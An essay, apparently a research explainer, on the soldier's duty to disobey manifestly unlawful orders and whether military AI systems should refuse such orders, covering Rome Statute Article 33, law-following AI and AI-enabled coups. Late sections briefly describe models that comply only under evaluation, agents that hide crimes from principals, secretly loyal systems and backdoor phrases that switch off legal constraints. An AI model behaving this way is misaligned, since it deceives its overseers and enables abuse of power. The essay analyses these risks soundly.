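# Should Military AI Refuse Manifestly Unlawful Orders?

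## What must a soldier do when an order is manifestly unlawful?

A manifestly unlawful order is one that would be obviously criminal to a person of ordinary sense and understanding, such as an officer's order to shoot a prisoner. Armies depend on obedience and punish soldiers who disobey, but most states accept that a soldier must refuse a plainly criminal order and is personally responsible for the crime if he carries it out.

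States made that rule for people. Armed forces now also give instructions to software and machines, and some weapons, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, argue that advanced military robots should refuse orders too, sometimes even lawful ones. Whether a machine can hold a duty at all is a separate question. The soldier's position comes first because the arguments about machines take their vocabulary from it, and because people who use that vocabulary often confuse two rules. One rule determines when obedience excuses a soldier who has committed a crime, and the other determines when he must not obey.

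### The law that an order can break

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015) treats military necessity, humanity and honor as the foundation for the law's more specific principles. A few of those principles govern attacks, and they often come up in legal debates about military AI.

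The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack on a legitimate target if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The principle of precautions requires an attacker to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target beforehand, and choose weapons and tactics that keep incidental harm low.

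These rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined it, but much of its content applies to non-members as customary law, meaning rules that states follow in practice and accept as binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a large study of that custom in 2005. Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* gives the resulting rules and marks whether each applies in wars between states, in civil wars or in both.

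Soldiers also work under rules of engagement, a state's directives on when its military may use force. These are often stricter than IHL. A soldier who breaks them may face discipline without committing a war crime, so an order to break them is not necessarily criminal.

### When obedience excuses

The superior orders defence is the plea of a subordinate on trial for a crime that he is not guilty because a superior ordered the act. *The History of the Defence of Superior Orders* (Takemura, 2015) traces it to 1474, when Peter von Hagenbach, governor of Breisach, stood trial for murder, arson and rape and pleaded that he had obeyed his master. The judges convicted him and stripped him of his knighthood.

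Lawyers have since answered the plea in very different ways. In 1906 Lassa Oppenheim, then a leading authority on international law, wrote that soldiers could not be punished for violations they committed under orders, because only their commanders were responsible. Britain and the United States accepted the defence until late in the Second World War, according to the textbook chapter *Obedience to Orders, the First Defense*. The Allies then rejected it for the trial of the Nazi leadership. Under Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter, a superior's order could reduce a defendant's punishment but could not clear him of guilt.

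A German court had taken a position between these two in 1921, in the case of the *Llandovery Castle*, a hospital ship that a German submarine sank in 1918 before firing on the survivors' lifeboats. The judges held that a subordinate need not question his superior's orders and may assume they are legal. He loses that protection when everyone, himself included, knows the order to be "without any doubt whatever against the law" (translation quoted in Garraway, 1999, *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*).

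Garraway, a colonel in the British army's legal service, helped to negotiate the treaty that now contains the best-known version of the rule. This is the *Rome Statute* of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Some delegations in Rome wanted the Nuremberg standard. Others, chiefly the United States, feared for soldiers who must act quickly on orders whose legality they cannot check. Their compromise, Article 33, starts from the position that an order does not relieve anyone of responsibility, and then allows an exception on three conditions:

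1. the person was under a legal obligation to obey the government or superior in question;
2. the person did not know that the order was unlawful;
3. the order was not manifestly unlawful.

The accused must meet all three conditions. On Garraway's reading, a civil servant who risked only dismissal by refusing fails the first, because that risk is not legal compulsion. A soldier who knew the order was criminal fails the second, even if it looked lawful to others. A soldier who honestly believed the order was lawful fails the third if it was plainly unlawful.

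The article's second paragraph says that orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. This leaves the defence available only for war crimes, and Garraway expects it to succeed rarely even there, since most war crimes are obvious. He defends the article as a return to what the Nuremberg drafters had intended. They had written their strict rule for a tribunal that would try the leaders, and a Soviet negotiator, General Nikitchenko, questioned at the time whether such men could properly be said to carry out a superior's orders. Paola Gaeta, a scholar of international criminal law, disagreed in the same year as Garraway, treating the article as a departure from customary law.

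The ICC first ruled on Article 33 in 2024, in its judgment on Al Hassan, a member of the police that the armed group Ansar Dine ran in Timbuktu. The judges covered the defence in three of the judgment's 822 pages and found that his lawyers had not substantiated it, but they interpreted the article anyway. They held that the defence is available to people who commit a crime but not to those who aid one, and that an order to commit a war crime is always manifestly unlawful if the same conduct amounts to a crime against humanity.

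In Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, Fin-Jasper Langmack, a lawyer at the German foreign ministry, criticises both steps. A soldier ordered to arrange transport from a distant command post may find the crime harder to recognise than the soldier who pulls the trigger. Some crimes against humanity, such as severe deprivation of liberty in violation of fundamental rules of international law, take legal knowledge to recognise. Langmack reads the second paragraph of Article 33 as a diplomatic concession to the states that wanted strict liability. If he is right, the paragraph is poor evidence of what a soldier can recognise at a glance.

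### When a soldier must refuse

The duty to disobey applies when the soldier receives the order. The ICRC study states it as Rule 154: "Every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order." Under Rule 155, the defence of superior orders fails if the subordinate knew that the act was unlawful, or should have known because it was manifestly unlawful.

Lawyers differ on which of these two rules follows from the other. Colangelo (2018), in *The Duty to Disobey Illegal Nuclear Strike Orders*, derives the duty from the loss of the defence: a soldier who can go to prison for obeying must have both a duty and a right to refuse. The ICRC's commentary on Rule 154, which Takemura quotes, records courts that reasoned the other way, rejecting the defence because soldiers had a duty to disobey such orders. The difference matters little in practice for human beings, whom a court can punish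 either way, but Colangelo's argument cannot establish a duty for anything that no court can punish.

The rules also differ in reach, as four situations show.

| The order | What international law requires of the soldier | If he obeys and stands trial |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No refusal; his own country's law obliges him to obey | No crime to excuse |
| Unlawful, but neither obvious nor known to him | No duty to refuse under Rule 154 | Article 33 can excuse a war crime |
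| Unlawful and not obvious, but he knows | Rule 154, as worded, does not reach the case | The defence fails |
| Manifestly unlawful | He must refuse | The defence fails |

Rule 154 does not require the soldier in the third row to refuse the order, and Article 33 gives that soldier no defence. National law often fills this gap by requiring soldiers to refuse any order to commit a crime.

No treaty protects a soldier who refuses a manifestly unlawful order. Article 77 of the 1973 draft of Additional Protocol I would have barred punishment for refusing an order that would amount to a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions or the Protocol. It would also have restricted the superior orders defence. The article won a majority at the diplomatic conference but not the two-thirds it needed, so it was left out. The 1949 conference that wrote the Geneva Conventions had already rejected an ICRC text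 on superior orders, commenting that it had not met to work out international penal law. Soldiers who refuse therefore depend on customary international law and whatever protection their own state gives them.

### How obvious is obvious?

Courts have had to define "manifestly", and the most quoted attempt comes from Israel. On 29 October 1956, as Israel went to war with Egypt, the Israeli Border Police moved a curfew on Arab villages near the Jordanian border forward to 5 p.m. Villagers working outside their villages had no way of knowing. Major Shmuel Malinki, the battalion commander, told his officers to shoot anyone out of doors after that hour. When one of them asked about people coming home from work, Malinki made it clear that he wanted no one spared. At Kafr Qasim the police stopped group after group of returning labourers, including women and children, and killed nearly fifty people.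 Officers in neighbouring villages had the same order but let the villagers go home.

A military court convicted Malinki and seven others in 1958 and rejected their plea of superior orders, though all eight had left prison by 1960. The judges wrote that the mark of a manifestly unlawful order should "fly like a black flag above the order given". They meant an illegality that is obvious and revolting, not one that only a legal expert could find. One of the judges, Benjamin Halevy, later sat on the Jerusalem court that tried Adolf Eichmann, and that court repeated the phrase in its judgment, from which Langmack quotes it.

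The American test comes from the My Lai massacre. On 16 March 1968, a US infantry company entered a South Vietnamese hamlet, met no resistance and killed several hundred unarmed people. Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of the platoons, had villagers herded together and shot, many of them in a ditch. He claimed that his captain, Ernest Medina, had ordered the company to kill everyone there, which Medina denied. A court-martial convicted Calley in 1971 of murdering at least 22 people. The standard the military courts applied excuses a subordinate who follows an unlawful order unless he knew it was unlawful or "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. A former Army lawyer's column in Deccan Herald quotes the standard at length.

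Calley's lawyers argued on appeal that this test was too demanding. Because an army drafts people of all abilities, they said, the test should ask whether a person of the "commonest understanding" would see that the order was unlawful. In 1973, the majority of the Court of Military Appeals thought the wording made no difference, because even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam would know that he could not kill infants and unarmed captives. A dissenting judge would have ordered a new trial under the lower standard.

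The Israeli judges described a quality of the order, and the American judges described an imagined person who receives it. Canada's code of conduct for its forces combines the two ideas, calling an order manifestly unlawful if it "shocks the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person". Each formula works well on massacres, but each depends on a human reaction without listing the features of an order that provoke it.

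### National versions

The wording that reaches a soldier is his own country's, and Grimal and Pollard's comparison of military manuals and laws turns up real differences.

Under a 1984 US Army field manual, soldiers must promptly obey all legal orders and are "obligated to disobey an order to commit a crime". British doctrine similarly requires personnel to obey lawful commands and disobey unlawful ones. Grimal and Pollard class both duties as narrow, because a soldier only has to distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones. That classification is doubtful, because a duty to refuse every unlawful command, taken literally, is wider than Rule 154, which covers only manifestly unlawful ones. But the test for punishment narrows the duty, since an American soldier who obeys an unlawful order is liable only if he knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. The Pentagon's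 own manual also refers to "clearly illegal orders".

In Australia, a soldier who receives an ambiguous order should seek clarification, and if he cannot get any, whatever he does must comply with the law of armed conflict. The Defence Force Discipline Act of 1982 excuses obedience to an unlawful order only if the person did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that it was unlawful. Walker-Munro writes in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that, under the Act, soldiers may presume an order is lawful if it is not clearly illegal and comes from an officer acting within his competence, and that how they should handle doubts depends on their rank and experience and on whether there is an emergency.

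Germany's rule is a reaction to its past, when soldiers swore unconditional obedience to Hitler personally. A German soldier may refuse an order that violates human dignity, his own or someone else's, or that serves no official purpose. He must refuse an order if carrying it out would be a crime. The permission to refuse is broader than the duty to refuse, and the two are easy to confuse.

In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court upheld this permission when it cleared an army major who had refused to work on a software project because he feared it would support the war in Iraq. In 2006 an American officer, First Lieutenant Ehren Watada, refused to deploy to Iraq because he thought the war itself was illegal. He left the Army with an "other than honorable" discharge. US military courts have consistently held that the duty to disobey does not extend to the decision to wage war.

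The Democratic Republic of the Congo goes furthest on paper. Article 28 of its constitution relieves every individual and every state agent of the duty to obey an order that manifestly infringes human rights, public freedoms or morality. Including morality extends the test well beyond the law of war. But the article permits refusal without requiring it, and the person who refuses must prove that the order was manifestly illegal.

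### The risk on both sides

Refusing a lawful order is an offence. Under Article 90 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, willfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful command carries a maximum penalty of death in wartime. The British maximum is ten years in prison. American courts may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so a soldier who disobeys does so at his own risk. The inference does not apply to patently criminal orders. The *Sourcebook* (2025) from the Orders Project, a group that connects American service members with lawyers, describes this as a balancing act, because they may get into trouble for disobeying a lawful order or for obeying one that later proves unlawful.

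A soldier who rightly refuses an order may still suffer severely for it. In a passage that the ICRC reprints in its casebook, one of the Nuremberg tribunals conceded that its rule forced a commander to choose between punishment by his own lawless government and lawful punishment for the crime, but it still held him to that choice. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, faced a harsher choice in July 1995. By his account, his superiors told him to join an execution squad near Srebrenica or line up with the victims. The Yugoslavia tribunal convicted him, and its trial judges said in 1996 that individuals have a duty to disobey manifestly illegal orders. A threat of death falls under a separate plea, duress, which did not acquit him either.

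With stakes like these, states have good reason to demand refusal only where a soldier can hardly be mistaken. The former Army lawyer writing in Deccan Herald contrasts two orders from the war in Iraq, where he served. In one, a commander on the ground asks a pilot to bomb a farmhouse into which insurgents have reportedly fled. The pilot cannot see who is inside, and when he asks about civilians, he hears that a military lawyer has cleared the strike. In the other, a company commander tells a platoon leader to kill a captured bomb-maker. The former Army lawyer thinks the pilot should drop the bomb, because he lacks the information to second-guess an assessment made by people who had more of it. He thinks the platoon leader should refuse, because he already has all the information he needs to judge the order.

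Soldiers in combat also don't always have time to deliberate, and an article in War on the Rocks compares the demand that they draw fine legal distinctions or face court-martial to sailing between Scylla and Charybdis. Colangelo argues that military command would crumble if subordinates second-guessed every order of debatable legality. He takes his cut-off from Mark Osiel, an American law professor, who holds that an order is not manifestly illegal if a soldier must use situational judgment to see that it is unlawful. By this standard, orders to fire on shipwrecked sailors or to kill people who have surrendered are manifestly unlawful.

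Grimal and Pollard count breaches of both distinction and proportionality among the manifestly unlawful acts. An order to shoot people whom everyone present knows to be civilians easily qualifies. A disproportionate strike usually does not, because its illegality becomes apparent only after someone weighs expected civilian deaths against expected military advantage, and Osiel excludes that kind of situational judgment. Unless the imbalance is grotesque, the duty to disobey therefore does not cover proportionality, which remains the responsibility of the people who plan and approve the attack.

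Whether an order is obviously unlawful also depends on the recipient's post. Garraway gives the example of expanding bullets, which the Rome Statute prohibits. Few private soldiers could tell such a bullet from a lawful one, so a private who fires what the army issued him is in a very different position from the officer who chose the ammunition. Colangelo argues that a nuclear strike near civilians is most likely manifestly illegal if conventional weapons could achieve the same or a similar military objective, and that only people with enough information to refuse can be liable for obeying. The officers who advise on targets know what the alternatives are, but the crew that launches the missile may not.

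## Can a machine have a duty to disobey?

Under current law, no machine has a duty to disobey. The soldier's duty to disobey binds a person, whom a court can punish for carrying out a criminal order. A machine is not a legal person, and no court can punish it.

Most legal systems separate subjects of law, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which hold neither. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports that AI counts as an object everywhere the law has ruled on it. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), AI systems remain property under current law, so they bear no duties and incur no direct liability. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* likewise says that the rules on attacks bind persons, not weapons, and that "an inanimate object could not assume an 'obligation' in any event".

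Grimal and Pollard disagree, arguing that the customary duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order applies to increasingly autonomous technologies as well as to soldiers. Their case depends on the premise that future machines will decide well enough to count, at first sight, as "conscious". They acknowledge the legal scholar Tetyana Krupiy's objection that disobeying an unlawful order takes agency and nuanced reasoning. A machine that had both would be able to follow the rule, but lawmakers or courts would still have to decide that the rule binds it.

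### Control over a weapon and command over a person

Some lawyers think an autonomous weapon system, which picks its own targets once activated, already has a role something like a soldier's. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) reached this view in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* by considering a problem of proof. A commander who launches an autonomous cyber weapon to kill civilians is guilty of a war crime. But if he sends it into a changing environment where it picks targets he did not foresee, a prosecutor may be unable to show that he intended or knew of the result.

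Buchan and Tsagourias's solution is superior responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. It applies to autonomous weapons only if they count as subordinates. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that they do, because soldiers and autonomous weapons both make bounded decisions inside an organised system of command. The difference they see is that commanders control weapons by technical means and soldiers by personal, physical or institutional means.

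Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the comparison of autonomous weapons to subordinates. Superior responsibility requires "effective control", which the ICC defines as the material ability to prevent or repress crimes or to submit them to the competent authorities. The court's 2016 trial judgment on Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader later acquitted on appeal, listed signs of such control, including the power to promote, remove and discipline members of the force, and whether the commander represents the ideology his followers share. Spadaro points out that discipline, promotion and ideology make sense only for human beings. A commander can withdraw an autonomous weapon or confine it to an area, but he can do that with any weapon, so this power does not make the weapon a subordinate.

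Punishment is the harder obstacle. A commander must punish a subordinate's crime himself or hand the case to those who can. He can do neither with a machine, so he could never fulfil part of the duty the doctrine puts on him. Spadaro thinks that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon hardly achieves retribution, deterrence, rehabilitation or incapacitation, the usual aims of punishment. Incapacitation is her weakest example, since switching a weapon off does stop it. The other three aims require someone who can deserve a penalty, fear it or reform.

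Spadaro and her opponents also disagree about what counts as a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias think it is enough that the weapon commits a prohibited act, such as striking civilians. They compare the machine to a subordinate whom the law excuses, for example because of diminished mental capacity, while his commander remains liable. Spadaro answers that excuses cover exceptional cases, whereas a machine can never form the intent that a war crime requires.

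She writes about the commander's liability, but her argument also bears on refusal, because the duty to disobey presupposes a subordinate who receives an order. She quotes Marco Sassòli, a scholar of IHL, who holds that weapon systems and human beings differ in kind. Combatants are human beings, and legal obligations are addressed only to human combatants. On that view, the ICRC's rule that "every combatant" must disobey manifestly unlawful orders cannot include a machine.

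Part of Spadaro's case may weaken as the technology changes. She argues that commanders cannot properly train autonomous weapons as they train soldiers, because the weapons lack common sense and basic morality. That description fits a missile with a target-recognition program better than a system built on a language model, which can read a rule and apply it to new facts, if imperfectly. Her point about punishment does not depend on how capable the machine is. She accepts that states might one day give autonomous weapons legal personality, as many already do for corporations.

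### A law that gives a machine nothing to violate

Lawyers outside the military face the same problem with AI agents, systems that take actions as well as give answers. Some propose law-following AI, meaning agents that refuse illegal actions even when their principal, the person or body they act for, orders them. Cullen O'Keefe, one of the main advocates, concedes that the phrase has no literal meaning yet. In O'Keefe (2025), *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, he compares it to "cows should follow the law". The law imposes duties on persons, so neither a cow nor an AI agent has any legal duties to violate.

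One way out is a legal fiction in which courts would treat an AI agent as having broken the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. This requires no new legal category, and lawyers already reason this way about immunity. The King of England may be immune from prosecution, but people can still ask whether an act of his would be unlawful without that immunity. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) starts from a similar observation that the actions of AI agents in the world will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever the agents' legal status.

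O'Keefe thinks the fiction will become harder to sustain. AI agents may copy themselves, deal with hundreds of people at once or erase their own memories, and a judge would have to imagine a human doing the same. The fiction also cannot cover a law written only for AI, since no human could break it. And it complicates the rule that makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongs, because that rule requires the employee to have committed one.

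*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) calls an entity a "legal actor" if the law attributes actions to it and imposes duties on it. A legal actor need not be a legal person, because an entity can have rights without duties or duties without rights. The law already protects young children, comatose patients and even corpses while expecting little or nothing of them. Slavery is a notorious precedent for duties without rights, but the paper cites it only for completeness and rejects it as a model. Its main argument for imposing duties on AI is that AI can respond to them. Nobody blames the knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, requiring it to do so would be reasonable.

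They expect the objection that most crimes require a state of mind. They answer that intention is at least largely a disposition to pursue an end, whether or not the system experiences anything, and that developers already try to train such dispositions into their systems. They would also let the law attribute mental states in whichever way best protects society. A court trying a person for murder cannot reason so freely, because it has to be fair to the accused. This approach becomes less like the law that binds soldiers as it becomes more useful for regulating machines.

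*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises opposing criticisms of the proposal made at the workshop, held in Cambridge in August 2025. Some participants feared that duties on machines would deflect attention from the companies that build them. Others thought duties alone would not work, because a court might need to give an agent counsel, an appeal and defences of its own to decide fairly whether it had broken the law. The organisers concede that this "seems correct", though they expect AI agents would need far fewer rights than most legal persons. A military version would face the question of defences immediately, because a soldier's duty to disobey comes with a defence for following orders that were not obviously criminal.

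Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the legal side is the easy part. Spain recognises entities without legal personality, such as investment funds and communities of property owners. These have their own tax numbers and assets, and courts can fine them in their own name. British authorised unit trusts are similar. An AI agent could have money set aside to pay damages. These precedents help less in an army than in a market, because a fine against a fund costs its investors money, while a fine against a state's own weapon would mostly move public money from one account to another.

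Her larger doubt is technical. She points to experiments in which models changed their behaviour when they could tell they were being evaluated, and warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent acts lawfully in tests and differently once oversight weakens. A legal duty would not prevent this by itself, because the threat of a penalty affects a machine only if someone has built it to respond to penalties.

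Another way to address the worry about deflection is to register each AI system as a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They note that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They are promoting their own architecture, and its value in defence is unproven, but such a registry would at least name someone who can answer for the machine.

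### Three meanings of "the machine should disobey"

Much of this disagreement comes from using one sentence for three different duties.

| Meaning | Who owes the duty | Position in current law |
|---|---|---|
| The machine itself must refuse | The machine | No such duty exists; O'Keefe et al. propose duties of this kind |
| The state must field only machines that refuse | The state, through those who buy, approve and deploy its weapons | No express rule; some support in weapons reviews and the duty to take precautions |
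| The people around the machine must refuse | Soldiers and commanders | Existing law, which the machine does not change |

### The state's duty to field machines that refuse

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this a weapons review. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the duty as covering foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. But a review that rejected a weapon because it would fire on prisoners whenever its operator told it to would also have to reject the rifles that every army has. Very few weapons would pass such a review, because soldiers can put almost any weapon to criminal use.

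The law has not needed rifles that can refuse orders because it relies on the person holding the rifle. IHL mostly regulates how armed forces use weapons and seldom how manufacturers design them. O'Keefe and colleagues cite nuclear weapons, whose legality the International Court of Justice tied mainly to the circumstances of their use. The exceptions are weapons that cannot be used lawfully because of their design, such as biological weapons, whose effects cannot be limited to soldiers, and weapons designed to cause unnecessary suffering, such as poisoned ones.

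A design rule is easier to defend when rules on use can no longer ensure compliance. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI agents may be such a case, because their workings are opaque, their errors can be systematic and the states deploying them may have little ability to supervise them. Suppose a navy replaces a crewed aircraft with a drone that carries out a commander's typed orders directly. The navy could expect the aircraft's pilot to refuse an order to fire on shipwrecked sailors. Reviewers who considered the drone's planned use would have good reason to ask what replaces that safeguard. Article 36 does not expressly require them to ask this, and a state could address the problem by putting a person back between the order and the weapon.

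The second legal basis is the duty to take precautions in Article 57 of the Protocol. Grimal and Pollard argue that because AI systems that question human decisions are a feasible way to prevent mistakes, future commanders will have to use them and respect their decisions not to follow orders. They compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which corrects the pilot's error. They also mention that the mechanism can fail. Investigators linked a malfunctioning anti-stall system to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet in 2019.

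Their argument supports less than they claim. A commander has to take only feasible precautions, and an army that does not own such a system can hardly breach the duty by failing to use it. If the danger is an honest mistake, a warning that the commander must read before confirming the attack may be a sufficient precaution. Article 57 protects civilians, so it does not cover a captured soldier whom an officer orders a machine to shoot. Other rules protect prisoners, and the Geneva Conventions oblige states to ensure respect for them, but they do not specify how to build a machine. Still, the duty to take precautions is easier to assign than a duty on the machine, because commanders already have it. Spadaro explains that breaching it is not in itself an international crime, but can make the state responsible.

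### The soldier who acts on a machine's output

A machine in the chain of command does not release the people around it from their own duties. Walker-Munro examines the soldier whose order rests on the output of an autonomous system. He discusses a scenario published by the Australian War College, in which an air force pilot relies on sensor data and AI assessments that lead to an order to attack a target. The order turns out to be unlawful.

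Walker-Munro concludes that the duty to disobey still applies when such systems are used, but in a different form. Soldiers must be aware that they might receive an unlawful order, especially when an autonomous system is involved, and be willing to ask whether it is lawful. If an order is ambiguous but clearly contemplates illegal conduct, they must refuse it. They also need to learn how the system interprets information and reaches its recommendations. Personnel must be able to check the system's output against other evidence, such as ground, aerial or satellite surveillance, before anyone issues an order.

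He would never let a system make a decision alone. Orders that involve no force against an enemy usually leave more time for checking, but he warns that errors in these orders can also kill. For example, a wrong recommendation during a flood could leave civilians to drown. People can reasonably trust machines they do not understand, as airline passengers trust an autopilot, but he adds that past reliability does not guarantee future performance.

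Most of these checks have to happen before the order reaches the pilot. If software has mislabelled a clinic as a command post and the order repeats the label, the order looks lawful, so the duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders does not apply. Australian law also excuses a soldier who could not reasonably have known that the order was unlawful. The main burden therefore falls on the staff who accepted the label, because they had the time and the means to question it.

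According to Spadaro, commanders must ensure that operators know how a system works, how it can malfunction and how to deactivate it, and must obtain reports on its attacks. A first malfunction that kills civilians may not be a crime, because no one had the necessary intent. But it puts the commander on notice, and to avoid liability afterwards he may have to stop using the system until it is fixed.

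### The meaning used from here on

From here on, "a machine should refuse" means that a state should field the machine only if it refuses. This puts the duty on governments and officials who can answer for a breach. Unlike a duty on the machine itself, it does not depend on whether a machine can have intentions or legal status. It also covers orders that pass from a commander to a weapon with no soldier in between who could refuse. Soldiers and commanders keep all their existing duties. No treaty yet explicitly imposes this requirement on states, so the arguments for it are about what states ought to do.

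The requirement needs a standard, and the legal fiction that O'Keefe finds too weak for courts provides one. Under it, a machine should refuse at least the orders that a soldier in its position would have to refuse. The comparison is easy for an order to shoot prisoners, but much harder for an instruction that only software could carry out, such as sending thousands of copies of a program into hospital and military networks at the same time.

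## What protection is lost if machines always obey?

A commander who wants to massacre a village needs other people to do it. Some of them may refuse, and others may later testify against him. If he commands machines that always obey, he does not have to persuade anyone. The argument for machines that refuse goes like this:

1. A large crime ordered from above takes many people to carry out.
2. Some of them may refuse, delay or report it, and a leader who expects this may never give the order.
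3. Machines that always obey can do these people's work.
4. A leader who has such machines can therefore commit crimes that his own subordinates would have stopped.

Large crimes plainly need many people. How many of those people refuse, and whether their refusals save anyone, is much less certain.

### AI henchmen

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that are loyal to their principals and have no built-in commitment to the law. A henchman will break the law whenever doing so serves its principal, but not at every opportunity. The paper compares it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because getting caught with the drugs would hurt him far more than driving faster would help him.

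O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan illustrate the danger with a hypothetical from the US Supreme Court. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the majority held that a president has absolute immunity from criminal prosecution for acts within his exclusive constitutional authority. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that this would protect a president who ordered the Navy's Seal Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Lawyers dispute her reading, but even if she is right, the immunity covers only the president. The team's members would still have a duty to refuse and could go to prison for murder if they obeyed. Nobody can meaningfully punish a team of AI agents, so it might carry out an order that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan hope no human soldier would obey.

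O'Keefe et al. set a longer version of the story in 2032. A president who is losing her re-election campaign has AI military advisers, some of which can relay her orders directly down the chain of command. This feature is meant to let her command the armed forces in a crisis if she cannot reach the secretary of defense. She uses it to order a team of AI agents that specialises in cyber operations to kill her opponent secretly. The killing would be murder under US military law and an attack on a civilian under the law of war, whether or not any court could try her. Normally the secretary of defense would hear of such an order before anyone acted on it, but the feature, though a sensible precaution, lets her bypass him.

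People can also obstruct crimes without refusing orders, as when an accomplice testifies against his superior for a lighter sentence. An AI agent has no such selfish motive, and its operators may be able to erase its memory. It might also hide its crimes from its own principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them. O'Keefe et al. also quote the behavioural scientists Nils Köbis, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, who observe that people usually do not ask outright when they delegate wrongdoing. They state the result they want and avoid looking at how the delegate achieves it. This is a problem for any machine that refuses only explicit criminal orders.

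Some of the examples involve harms other than killing. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine AI agents at the US tax authority that choose political opponents for audits and leave no record of a deliberate choice that someone could challenge in court. O'Keefe et al. describe a prison warden who permanently damages a prisoner's eyesight by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but if an AI agent runs the prison and the state is immune, he may have nobody to sue, because the relevant civil rights statute allows claims only against a "person".

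### Coups and drone armies

The same reasoning applies to a leader who wants to seize power. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) assess the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. They think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. AI systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attacks could replace many of those people, and their owner could make them loyal to him alone.

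Coups have failed because soldiers refused to act. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. O'Keefe et al. argue that civilian workers can also make a coup less profitable by resisting, when the economy depends on the work of many people. Replacing these workers with AI agents weakens this check too.

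Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in "The Adolescence of Technology", a January 2026 essay that Fortune (2026) described as a 20,000-word warning about the risks of AI. Amodei wrote that present autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". Autocracies that used AI instead would not have those limits. His main fear about autonomous weapons was that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He thought democracies such as Ukraine had legitimate uses for these weapons, so he did not reject them outright. He asked for great caution, and for more direct oversight as the systems grow more powerful, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

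WBUR (2026) broadcast further remarks by Amodei in March, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its model Claude. He said current AI systems are nowhere near reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He then raised the separate problem of overseeing large armies of drones or robots "where there aren't human soldiers to make the decisions about who to target". Better engineering could make such weapons reliable, but that would worsen the oversight problem, because a reliable drone army would be more useful to a tyrant.

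Some of what Amodei fears may be legal. In a February interview with New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he warned that AI could help the government get around the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. Reason (2026) reports his concern that AI could make sense of surveillance data that is now too plentiful to use. Amodei's essay gives the example of recording public conversations on a massive scale, which he thinks would probably be constitutional. Until now, no government has had enough staff to sort through that much speech. That shortage protected people even if no official refused an order, and a machine that refuses only unlawful orders would not restore the protection.

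Refusal is also useless against someone who has secretly arranged to bypass it. *AI-enabled coups* describes the danger that a developer could secretly make a system loyal to himself while it appears to serve the state. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise the related possibility of a "backdoor", such as a secret phrase that switches off the system's legal constraints.

### How often people refuse

The most famous experiments on obedience suggest that people do not automatically refuse harmful orders. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told volunteers to give another man an electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake and the man was working with Milgram. The switches were labelled from 15 to 450 volts, and the experimenter told volunteers to continue if they hesitated. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram reported that 26 of 40 men went to the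 last switch and that nobody stopped before 300 volts.

Two of Milgram's later variations on the experiment bear on the argument from many hands. In one, two actors posing as participants refused to continue, and 36 of the 40 real volunteers then also stopped before the end. In another, the volunteer did only a supporting task while someone else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 went along to the end. One refusal can therefore encourage others, but people are less likely to refuse if their own part in the crime is small. Most people in a modern military operation do supporting tasks.

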